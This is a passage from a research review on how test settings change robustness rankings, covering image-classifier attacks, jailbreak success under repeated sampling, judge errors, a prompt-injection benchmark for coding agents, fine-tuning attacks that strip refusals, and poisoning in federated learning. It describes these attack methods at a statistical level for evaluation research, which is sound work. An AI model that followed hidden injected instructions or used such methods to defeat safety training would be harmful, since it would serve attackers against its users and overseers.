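Adding points further out, alternately on the left and right, makes the lead switch any number of additional times, provided the boundaries move apart to make room. A researcher who tested only at 1 and 3 would find A ahead at both and might well assume that it is also ahead at 2.

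The proof covers only distributions constructed for it, so real classifiers may not behave so badly. Many researchers tested too few limits to find out. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on robustness from three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single limit, five at a few limits, and only five across a wide range.

The data can at least narrow the range of limits worth testing. If the permitted change is large enough to turn an image of one class into an image of another, an answer counted as an error may be correct. The smallest ℓ∞ distance that Risse and colleagues found between two images of different classes was 0.27 in CIFAR-10, or about 69 colour steps, so the limits in the table are well below it. In a collection of German traffic signs, the smallest distance was only 0.07. Researchers often use a limit of 0.3 for handwritten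 digits, where the smallest distance is 0.88, but that limit would be too large for the traffic signs.

### Thirty defences in 2026

Scionis and colleagues repeated the comparison with much stronger models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They ranked the models at ten limits using AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used for the RobustBench leaderboard. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places somewhere in the range. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two places.

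Counting places in the ranking can exaggerate the change, because many of the models have similar robust accuracy. At the leaderboard's ℓ2 limit of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 defences have robust accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%. A defence could pass all five by gaining less than two percentage points, which is barely more than the typical sampling error with 1,000 test images.

Some of the reversals are much too big for that explanation. At the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, one defence, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, keeps 71.1% accuracy, while another, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, keeps 58.9%. The second still overtakes the first at larger limits. On ImageNet, a defence that leads by almost nine points at the ℓ∞ reference limit of 4/255 is also overtaken at larger limits. That was the only ℓ∞ case Scionis and colleagues observed in which two defences swapped places beyond the reference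 limit, so most of the ranking changes on ImageNet probably happen at smaller limits, where a model's accuracy on clean images matters more.

Changing the distance measure reorders the models even more. The CIFAR-10 defence that lost its ℓ2 lead shares first place under ℓ∞ at 67.8%, but it keeps only 11.3% under ℓ1. The best defence under ℓ1 keeps 52.0%, and 35.5% under ℓ∞. Its developers had trained it against ℓ1 attacks, so the ranking largely reflects which attack each team prepared for. A summary score that covers the whole curve, such as the paper's Defence Optimality Index, avoids the choice of ε but still requires choosing a distance measure.

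### The same limit with a longer search

The experiments so far varied what the attacker may do, whereas Huang and colleagues varied only how hard the attack software searched. They took 42 pretrained vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use, and trained a simple classifier on top of each. They attacked the same 994 ImageNet images every time, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.25, and measured the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly after the attack. Each search used two step sizes, with five starting points for each size, and ran for either 10 or 200 steps from each starting point.

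The encoder that fell from 60.1% to 8.4% was ViT-B/16, a widely used model trained on labelled images. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller model from the same family trained on unlabelled images, lost 2.0 points. Any encoder that kept between 11% and 60% in the short search and lost as little as DINO would have overtaken ViT-B/16 in the long one. ViT-B/16 was an extreme case, but 17 of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points.

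An encoder's survival after 10 steps did not predict how many points it went on to lose. The Spearman correlation between the two was −0.006, so a good result in the short search was no evidence that the result would last. The 10-step and 200-step rankings could still agree to some extent, because an encoder with a big enough lead can lose many points and stay ahead.

Another number from the same short search did predict the losses. For each image, Huang and colleagues recorded the classifier's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest rival. They compared how far the margin dropped after a single large step (D₁) with how far it dropped after the 10-step search (D₁₀), and defined the drift as

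ρ = (D₁₀ − D₁) / L,

where L is the drop one would expect if the margin kept falling at its initial rate. If the margin falls in a nearly straight line, one step does almost all the damage and the drift is small. A large drift means that the search did better by turning away from its initial direction, and a search that is still profiting from turns after 10 steps will probably find more of them. Eight of the encoders illustrate the pattern:

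| Encoder | Median drift after 10 steps | Points lost between 10 and 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.18 | 3.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 0.41 | 11.4 |
| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 0.43 | 15.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.57 | 30.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 51.7 |
| Swin-B | 0.94 | 45.4 |

The correlation between drift and later loss was 0.811 over all 42 encoders and 0.882 in a separate group of 11. Drift is therefore useful to a researcher who can run the long search on only some of the candidates. The 17 encoders that lost at least 20 points included all 11 with the highest drift, but only five of the 11 with the best survival in the short search. A random choice of 11 would include between four and five on average. However, researchers can use drift only to identify which results to distrust, and they still need the long search to determine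 the final order.

Two hundred steps seem to be enough for this purpose. When Huang and colleagues used 500, the order of the losses hardly changed (a correlation of 0.996), although ViT-B/16's result fell a little further, from 8.2% to 5.9% in one comparison.

It is less clear how far the problem extends to models trained to resist attacks. Huang and colleagues tested four of these, and none lost accuracy when the search grew from 10 to 200 steps. But the limit of 0.25 is a twelfth of the ℓ2 limit that Scionis and colleagues take as the reference for ImageNet, and may have been too small to affect them. The 30 defences offer a better test. Tripling the search from 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image lowered their robust accuracy by at most 0.6 points at the ℓ∞ reference limit and by up to 3.2 at the ℓ1 limit. This is reassuring about long searches, but the defences were not tested with short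 ones. If each step uses two queries, the 10-step search on the encoders used about 200 queries per image and the 200-step search about 4,000, roughly as many as the shortest search on the 30 defences.

Scionis and colleagues save time by using the fact that more queries can lower a model's measured curve but never raise it. They reject a new defence without running the remaining queries if, after a short search, its curve already lies below that of an established defence that has been through the full search. The rule is sound as long as the full search came close to the true curve for the established defence. If it didn't, the new defence was rejected by comparison with an inflated score.

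The number of queries does not fully describe effort either, because software can waste them. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap between 90.9% and 26% for the same attack in two libraries to the default number of random starting points, which was five in one library and one in the other. More starting points normally make a search more thorough, but here they used up the cap of 2,000 queries before the attack had tried the smaller limits. On ImageNet, two versions of the attack, with different formulas for measuring how close the classifier was to an error, scored 97% and 39.1% under ℓ∞. Two papers can thus report the same attack, limit and number of queries even though one search was much more successful than the other.

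### When nearly every model fails

A strong enough attack makes every system fail, as it did with the spam filters, and leaves no differences to rank. This is called a floor effect. In the CIFAR-10 table, standard training has a robust error of 100% at 8/255, so any other method that failed completely would tie with it. Three of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences that Scionis and colleagues tested have a robust accuracy of exactly 0.0% at the ℓ∞ reference limit, so their order depends only on how the software sorts ties. Under ℓ2, five of the ten ImageNet models have a robust accuracy between 1.4% and 6.5%. Two of those, at 2.6% and 2.2%, differ by four images in a thousand.

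The opposite problem, a ceiling effect, occurs when an attack is too weak to do much damage. The models are then ranked by their accuracy on clean images, or they tie, like the four hardened encoders that lost no accuracy.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) normally measure robustness with a one-step attack and a 10-step attack at 8/255, and divide each result by the model's clean accuracy. When they used AutoAttack instead on 326 ImageNet models, they found a floor effect: the average score fell from 0.20 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.64, so the protocols broadly agreed but ordered many pairs of models differently.

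The floor effect distorted the results more when Hesse and colleagues combined robustness with eight other qualities, such as accuracy and size, into one overall ranking. They put the nine qualities on a common scale by expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. A robustness score of 0.7 is about 4.5 standard deviations above average under their usual protocol, but 22 under AutoAttack, because almost every other model scores near zero, which makes the standard deviation very small. No model can make up a deficit that large on the other qualities, and under AutoAttack adversarially trained models took all of the top five places.

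Hesse and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the weaker attacks. They point out that almost none of their other conclusions would change, and that users can give robustness less weight. But a wide spread of scores is useful only if it reflects robustness, and some of theirs probably reflects failed searches for adversarial examples. Nineteen models trained with a longer recipe but no adversarial training averaged 0.47 under the weaker attacks, close to the 0.52 average of 11 adversarially trained models. Under AutoAttack, the first group averaged 0.05 and the second 0.68.

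The rise from 0.52 to 0.68 suggests that the protocols differed in more than search effort, since a more thorough search at the same limit should not raise a score. AutoAttack probably ran with a smaller limit. If so, the fall from 0.47 to 0.05 is even more striking, because a smaller limit should have raised those models' scores.

Another way to keep scores from bunching near zero is to keep the search thorough and reduce the limit. Huang and colleagues did this after trying several values. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.4, most of their encoders failed, which left little to compare. Even at 0.25, they excluded two encoders from some analyses because fewer than 5% of the images survived a 50-step search. They chose 0.25 because it separates the remaining encoders, which doesn't show whether a real attacker would stay within that limit.

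## Experiments on language models: attempts, variance across prompts and test limits

An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same picture, but a chatbot picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request once and comply the next time. Because an attacker can ask again, testers have to decide how many attempts to allow. That number can reverse a ranking, just as ε can.

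### Success after several attempts

Suppose a test consists of a list of harmful requests, or prompts, and let q be the chance that a single attempt at a given prompt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − q)^k. The attack success rate after k attempts is then

ASR@k = the average over all prompts of 1 − (1 − q)^k.

Suppose there are two chatbots. Model A complies with each prompt 5% of the time (q = 0.05). Model B complies half of the time with a fifth of the prompts and never complies with the rest.

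| Attempts | ASR of model A | ASR of model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | A |
| 4 | 18.5% | 18.8% | A |
| 5 | 22.6% | 19.4% | B |
| 20 | 64.2% | 20.0% | B |
| 100 | 99.4% | 20.0% | B |

A company that suspends accounts after two or three refused requests has reason to prefer A. If attackers can run the model on their own computers, nobody limits their attempts, and B is the better choice.

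Model B levels off at 20% because its success rates vary so much from prompt to prompt. This is attack variance again, measured on success rates instead of scores. For two attempts, its effect has an exact formula. If m is the average of q over the prompts and v is its variance, then

ASR@2 = 2m − m² − v.

A model with q = 0.1 on every prompt has the same single-attempt ASR as B, but after two attempts its ASR is 19% and B's is 15%. This gap of 4 percentage points equals B's variance of 0.04. The formula is longer for more attempts, but spreading the success rates further apart around the same average still lowers ASR@k, because extra attempts add little on prompts that were already likely to succeed and nothing on prompts that never do.

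When k is large, the result depends almost entirely on how many prompts have success rates close to zero. After 100 attempts, a prompt with q = 0.05 is nearly as certain to succeed as one with q = 0.5, while a prompt with q = 0.001 has only a 10% chance.

### Best of 392 against a single try

In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested two jailbreaks, techniques for getting a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse, on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one called GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues traced how these rates were produced. Huang's method changes only the settings that govern how the model picks its words. For each prompt, Huang's team tried 49 combinations of settings, drew eight responses with each, and picked the most harmful-looking of the 392. GCG searches for text to add to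 the prompt. Huang's team ran this search for 500 steps but used only the final text and drew one response with it.

With 392 attempts, a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore little evidence of which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too, by counting a prompt as broken if any of 392 intermediate versions works. The newer method might still score higher, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

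To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 2, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of the 49 settings. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely word. The average success rate on a single attempt stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 success rate rose with temperature.

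As the temperature rose, many vulnerable prompts became somewhat less likely to succeed, while many that had practically never succeeded began to do so occasionally. The average did not show this change, but a hypothetical example illustrates how much it can matter over repeated attempts. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the likeliest word, so each prompt succeeds either always or never. If 20 prompts in 100 always succeed, the ASR is 20% after both one attempt and 49. If a higher temperature lowers the success rate of those 20 prompts to 80% and raises that of the other 80 from zero to 5%, the single-attempt average is still 20%, but the ASR after 49 attempts is about 94%.

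Chouldechova and colleagues describe this change as a rise in entropy, meaning that the success rates take more distinct values. In the invented example, however, the variance across prompts falls from 0.16 to 0.09, and a lower variance around the same average goes with a higher ASR@k.

Sending an unaltered prompt many times can succeed about as often as an elaborate jailbreak. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, allowing each about 50 attempts per prompt, but they sent the unaltered prompts only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, those single attempts succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 prompts to that model 50 times each at a high temperature, the success rate was 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88% on that model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different software to decide what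 counted as a success, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Even so, the jailbreaks that scored below 60% have not been shown to work better than sending the unaltered prompt 50 times.

Some of that 83% does not reflect unsafe behavior, because many of the 160 prompts are harmless. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate, and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two plainly acceptable requests. A model has no reason to refuse an acceptable request, and if it refuses by mistake, repeated attempts give it more chances to answer.

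### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Measuring ASR@1,000 on a few hundred prompts takes hundreds of thousands of responses for every combination of model and attack. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict it from far fewer. They assume that the success rates of the prompts follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many prompts have success rates near zero. Averaging (1 − q)^N over this distribution gives

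ASR@N = 1 − Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N this is close to 1 − C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β). The share of prompts that are still unbroken thus shrinks as a power of the number of attempts, and α determines how fast.

The researchers make n attempts at each prompt, count the successes, and fit α and β to the counts. They then forecast the share of prompts still unbroken after N attempts by multiplying the share unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^α. If 20% of the prompts are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 20% × 0.1^0.5, or about 6%.

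Putting each prompt's observed success rate straight into the formula for ASR@k would be simpler, but it would wrongly treat prompts that never succeeded in the sample as unbreakable. A prompt with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, yet it is almost certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts.

Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They used 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges (the software that decides whether a response is harmful). To measure the true success rates, they drew 10,000 responses to each request in every combination. Using 100 attempts per request, their method predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for the simple method. Their method's worst prediction was 82.5%, when the true figure was 88.6%.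 Its errors were more often underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test.

The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. It implies that no prompt has a success rate of exactly zero, so the predicted ASR always approaches 100% with enough attempts. That would be badly wrong for model B, which never complies with four fifths of its prompts. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that treats a share of prompts as unbreakable, but a few hundred failures cannot distinguish a success rate of zero from a rate of one in 100,000.

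Their results also show how the number of attempts affects rankings. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that adds learned text to the request starts well ahead of one that randomly changes letters and capitals. With one of the judges, the random changes overtake it by the fifteenth attempt. Feng and colleagues report this as a reversal between attacks, but their data allow the same comparison between the two models. In this table the one-attempt figures are the averages of the fitted distributions, α/(α + β), the 1,000-attempt figures are measurements, and bold marks the safer model:

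| Attack | Judge | GPT-4.1-mini, 1 attempt | Llama 3.1 8B, 1 attempt | GPT-4.1-mini, 1,000 attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter changes | HarmBench classifier | 15% | **5%** | **92.6%** | 97.6% |
| Random letter changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 13% | **3%** | 88.6% | **88.0%** |
| Learned additions | HarmBench classifier | **27%** | 68% | **75.2%** | 100.0% |
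| Learned additions | GPT-4.1-mini | **23%** | 57% | **72.2%** | 99.3% |
| Rewritten requests | HarmBench classifier | 20% | **10%** | 100.0% | **98.7%** |
| Rewritten requests | GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | **6%** | 98.4% | **92.7%** |

In the first row, the order of the models reverses at around 50 attempts, where the fitted curves cross. On a single attempt, the random changes work about three times as often on GPT-4.1-mini as on Llama, but GPT-4.1-mini has many more requests with success rates close to zero. Its α is 0.37 and Llama's is 0.81, so after ten times as many attempts, about 43% of its unbroken requests are still unbroken, compared with 15% of Llama's.

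One reversal in six comparisons doesn't suggest that model rankings are generally unstable, though two models and three attacks are a small basis for any general claim. The reversal is also modest. The five-point gap at 1,000 attempts is about eight of the 159 requests, and with the other judge the models are practically tied. The choice of attack mattered more than the number of attempts. Llama looks far more vulnerable than GPT-4.1-mini to the learned additions, which is unsurprising because the developers of that attack trained it on an earlier Llama model.

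Feng and colleagues also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of the requests. Random letter changes needed 484 attempts against Llama, and the estimate from 200 attempts per request was 466. This number may be more useful than a success rate to a company that can limit how often people try.

### Errors by the judge

The first two rows of the table differ only in the judge, and the models change places at 1,000 attempts. Judges make two kinds of error. Suppose a judge catches a share t of the truly harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If a model's true success rate for attackers is s, the expected measurement is

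measured ASR = t × s + f × (1 − s).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can get different scores even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In their example, half of the attacks on each system truly succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The judge catches 76% of the harmful responses from the first system and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The measured success rate is therefore too low for the first system, at 46%, and too high for the second, at 60%.

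Researchers who know t and f can recover the true rate as (measured ASR − f)/(t − f), which gives 50% for both systems. They have to estimate t and f separately for each system, though, by having people label a sample of its responses. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies of jailbreaks rarely check a judge's accuracy separately for each model.

Different judges have ranked real models in opposite orders. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues on two Anthropic models. A rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. At least one judge must have been badly wrong about at least one model.

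False alarms inflate the measured ASR more as the number of attempts grows, so a judge that is good enough for ASR@1 may be useless for ASR@100. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent. A model that never does anything harmful would then have a measured ASR of 1% after one attempt, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. Real errors probably aren't independent, since a judge that correctly recognises one refusal will tend to recognise similar ones, so these figures are closer to a worst case.

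*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge more thoroughly than the other studies in this group. It tested AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in files or other material that the agent reads while it works. The main judge was GPT-4o-mini, and three people independently labelled a sample of 219 runs without seeing its verdicts. The judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people agreed that the agent had followed the hidden instructions. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the error rate over all runs was probably lower. A majority vote of three judges from different companies agreed with people far better and caught about 95% of the successful attacks.

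Despite these errors, the ranking hardly depended on the judge. When the three judges separately scored the same 2,996 runs, the rank correlations between their orderings of the models were 0.92 to 0.95. The success rates in this benchmark range from 3% to 42%, so most of the differences are large compared with the judges' errors. Judge errors matter more when two models are only a few points apart.

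### Limits on cost and length

In INFUSE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate. The judge found that attacks succeeded in 3.2% of its runs, compared with 8.4% for the next-best models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the 3.2% as robustness, because a spending cap had cut runs short. Each task was limited to 20 to 60 steps and one to three dollars. If a run stops before the agent has reached the hidden instructions or had time to act on them, the attack counts as a failure.

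A dollar limit also affects models unequally, because a model that charges more per word does less work before reaching it. Other figures fit this explanation. Without any attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 62.5% of its tasks by the judge's count, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 92.5% for GPT-5. Nguyen and colleagues also used automatic checks for concrete traces of a successful attack, such as a changed password file. By that measure, the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 11.4%, and the model fell from first place to seventh among the 19 models.

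None of this proves that the model would have done badly with a bigger budget. Attacks tend to succeed more often against models that take more steps on ordinary tasks, with a correlation of about 0.5. But when Nguyen and colleagues compared runs by the same model, longer runs were no more likely to end in a successful attack. The safest conclusion is that the experiment did not measure how robust Claude Sonnet 4.6 is.

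The software through which an agent acts can also change the results. In the main experiment, every model used the same simple program that runs one command at a time. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack in which the attack had worked and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22% of the attacks worked again. Part of the drop may be due to chance, because some of these attacks would also have failed on a second try in the original program. The drop also differed between models. In Claude Code, 19% of the attacks on GPT-4o-mini worked again, compared with 28% of those on Claude Haiku 4.5, even though GPT-4o-mini had been about five times as vulnerable in the original program. The figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 is based on only 25 cases, but a ranking from one program still needs checking before anyone applies it to another.

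Many chatbot tests also stop after a single exchange, which makes some responses impossible to classify. Among the prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that Llama 3 had answered a request for policy proposals for a candidate by asking for more details. It had neither refused nor produced anything that broke the rules. A user would supply the details, and the next response would show whether the model was willing to help. A model that asks questions before complying will therefore look safer in a single-exchange test than one that complies immediately, although an attacker would eventually get the same help from both.

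### Attacks that retrain the model

People who have a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can try to remove its refusals without relying on prompts. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of their own. Several research groups have proposed defences meant to make refusals survive fine-tuning. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, with and without such defences, against nine attacks.

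Fine-tuning has many settings, and a poor choice can make an attack fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Hossain and colleagues therefore searched for good settings separately for each model and attack, using software to try 40 combinations for each pair. They varied how far each training step moves the weights, whether that distance shrinks over time, the number of steps (up to 1,024) and the format of the training text. For attacks that train a small add-on instead of the original weights, they also varied the add-on's size. They did not tune an attack on the model's internal representations because tuning it would have taken too much computation.

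The search then kept the combination that produced the most harmful model, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives higher scores to detailed and convincing answers to harmful requests. It considered only combinations that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Without that restriction, the search can select a model that complies with every request but retains very little knowledge. In one unrestricted case, Qwen3-8B's test score fell from 59% to 18%. The 10% cap also affects the results, since relaxing it to 20% noticeably raised the harmfulness of two of the smaller Qwen models.

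With tuned settings, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Differences between models did not always reflect differences in safety. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks and its 8-billion-parameter relative averaged 0.84, but the two refused almost equally often. The smaller model was less harmful mainly because it wrote worse answers.

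The defences did much worse in these experiments than their developers had reported. According to a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues that the paper cites, developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have found no defence that lasts beyond several hundred. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On two of the models, four of the defences left the average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended figure. Two other defences badly damaged the Llama models, cutting their test scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

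This may be unfair to the defences, since the attacks had tuned settings while the defences had their developers' defaults, and several of the defences were designed to stop weaker attacks. To address both points, Hossain and colleagues tuned two of the defences against a weakened attack, which used at most 64 training steps and a training set in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. They then searched again for the best settings of both the weak and the strong attack against each tuned defence, so that a poor search wouldn't put either attack at a disadvantage.

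Against the weakened attack, tuning helped a great deal in one case. A defence called Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with either defence on every model, tuned or not. A developer who tested only one attack could therefore have concluded either that Booster nearly solves the problem on Qwen3-8B or that it does nothing, depending on the attack. The two attacks differed in both the number of training steps and the share of harmful examples, so the experiment doesn't show which difference made the defence work against the weakened one.

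## Experiments on the attacked share: poisoned training and mixed streams of inputs

The attacked share can be the share of a model's training data that an attacker controls, or the share of its incoming inputs. A spammer who slips mislabelled messages into a spam filter's training data may change every decision the filter later makes. If the spammer only sends spam, the filter stays the same, but the share of spam among incoming messages affects how much its missed spam matters compared with its false alarms.

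### Federated learning

Most experiments on poisoned training involve federated learning, in which many participants train one model without handing over their data. A typical use is predicting the next word on a phone keyboard. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the phones. Each phone trains the model a little on its owner's typing and sends back an update, a list of changes to the model's weights. The server then averages the updates and applies the average to the model.

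As with review scores, one participant can skew a plain average, here by sending enormous numbers. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. The server can take the median of each weight separately. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each weight, as many on each side as there are suspected attackers, and averages the rest. Norm-bounding shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

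Some of these rules reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared them on CIFAR-10 images divided among 1,000 participants. The plain average, the trimmed mean and norm-bounding all reached 86.6% accuracy, but the median reached 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%.

### How many participants an attacker could control

Earlier researchers who studied attacks on a model's overall accuracy assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of participants. Google's keyboard app had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have needed to control 250 million phones to reach even 25%. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit at 0.1% for data poisoning, where the attacker can only feed bad data to the app, and at 0.01% for model poisoning, where the attacker breaks into the phone and writes the update directly.

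Their argument is mainly about cost. At their price of $25 a phone, 250 million phones would cost more than $6 billion, and 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. An attacker with that many phones could use them for bank fraud instead. The limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones.

At these shares, a model trained with plain averaging stayed fairly accurate:

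| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper the losses are about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning.

Plain averaging does well here largely because the server selects only a few participants in each round. If it selects 50 at random, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker when 0.01% of all participants are malicious, compared with practically every round when 20% are.

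The researchers' decision to record the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round also helps. In their model poisoning attack, a single update is large enough to ruin an undefended model and prevent further learning. The last column may therefore show the model's accuracy shortly before the server first selected an attacker, and a company that used the model from the final round could get far lower accuracy.

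Even so, the results show that the assumed share of attackers can change the choice of defence. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging under either attack was at least 36 points more accurate than Krum without an attack. If 20% of participants sent ruinous updates, the model would learn nothing under plain averaging, and Krum would be better.

At realistic shares, norm-bounding, the trimmed mean and a version of Krum that averages several updates each lost less than one point of accuracy, so these more practical rules were almost impossible to rank. Norm-bounding is then the obvious choice, because it takes little more computing than a plain average. When the share rose to 10% on FEMNIST, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm-bounding, although in theory the trimmed mean tolerates a share of up to 25%.

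Whether 0.1% is realistic depends on how the attacker gets in. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, point out that some studies assume a few compromised devices, under 1% of the total, while others assume many fake ones, over 10%. An attacker can run many fake phones on one computer with free software, so a large share is plausible on any platform that doesn't check whether its participants are real. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that large companies do check. Large shares also arise easily in small groups. If 20 banks train a model together, one dishonest bank makes up 5% of participants, though contracts and the risk of prosecution may deter it from attacking.

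Researchers have mostly tested defences designed since then against large shares of attackers too. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that only 24% had tested systems with very many participants, of whom the server selects a few each round. They also trained a language model on posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, selecting 50 users per round. An attack by 20% of users seriously damaged plain averaging, but the same attack had no effect at low shares. Khan and colleagues give the threshold as 5% in one place and 2% in another.

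At a 2% share, an average round includes one attacker, so luck in the selection cannot explain this result. The attackers presumably sent much smaller updates than the attackers in the earlier study, where a single attacker would have been enough to stop the training. A share that is safe under one attack may therefore be unsafe under another.

### Defences that change places as the share grows

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares seven aggregation rules, including TQ, which it proposes. Three of the rules resemble methods for averaging review scores. TQ discards any update beyond a cutoff, Huber's rule limits the pull of distant updates without discarding them, and MCA gives updates less weight the further away they are. The geometric median picks the point with the smallest total distance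 to all the updates.

The researchers ran six attacks against each rule on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants. This table gives each rule's lowest accuracy across the six attacks. The figures come from the paper's detailed results, which do not match some of the minimums it prints.

| Rule | 2 attackers (8%) | 3 attackers (12%) | 4 attackers (16%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TQ | 67.4% | 67.7% | 68.2% |
| Median | 59.9% | 56.4% | 51.2% |
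| Geometric median | 58.8% | 56.8% | 53.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 56.0% | 50.9% | 46.8% |
| MCA | 41.3% | 37.7% | 32.2% |
| Krum | 35.1% | 41.3% | 39.9% |
| Huber | 11.3% | 35.8% | 42.2% |

When the number of attackers doubles, Huber's rule rises from last place to fifth and MCA falls from fifth to last. Repeated runs of these two rules differed by only a few points, so the swap is unlikely to be due to chance.

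Surprisingly, Huber's rule improved when it faced more attackers. It did worst against an attack in which every attacker sends the honest average, reversed and multiplied by some factor. Wang and colleagues set the factor to 3(n − f)/f for f attackers among n participants, so it falls from 34.5 with two attackers to 15.75 with four. They also report that Huber's rule breaks down when updates are very large. Because the sweep changed both δ and p in the contamination model, the improvement may come from the weaker attack rather than the larger share of attackers.

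A reversal in their other sweep, on handwritten digits with 20 participants, is less reliable. Krum's worst result rose from 12.6% with five attackers to 65.0% with seven, while the median's fell from 88.1% to 57.8%. But the standard deviation of Krum's 65.0% was 48 points, about what two successful runs and one complete failure would give. If there were three runs, one more failure would have put Krum back behind the median.

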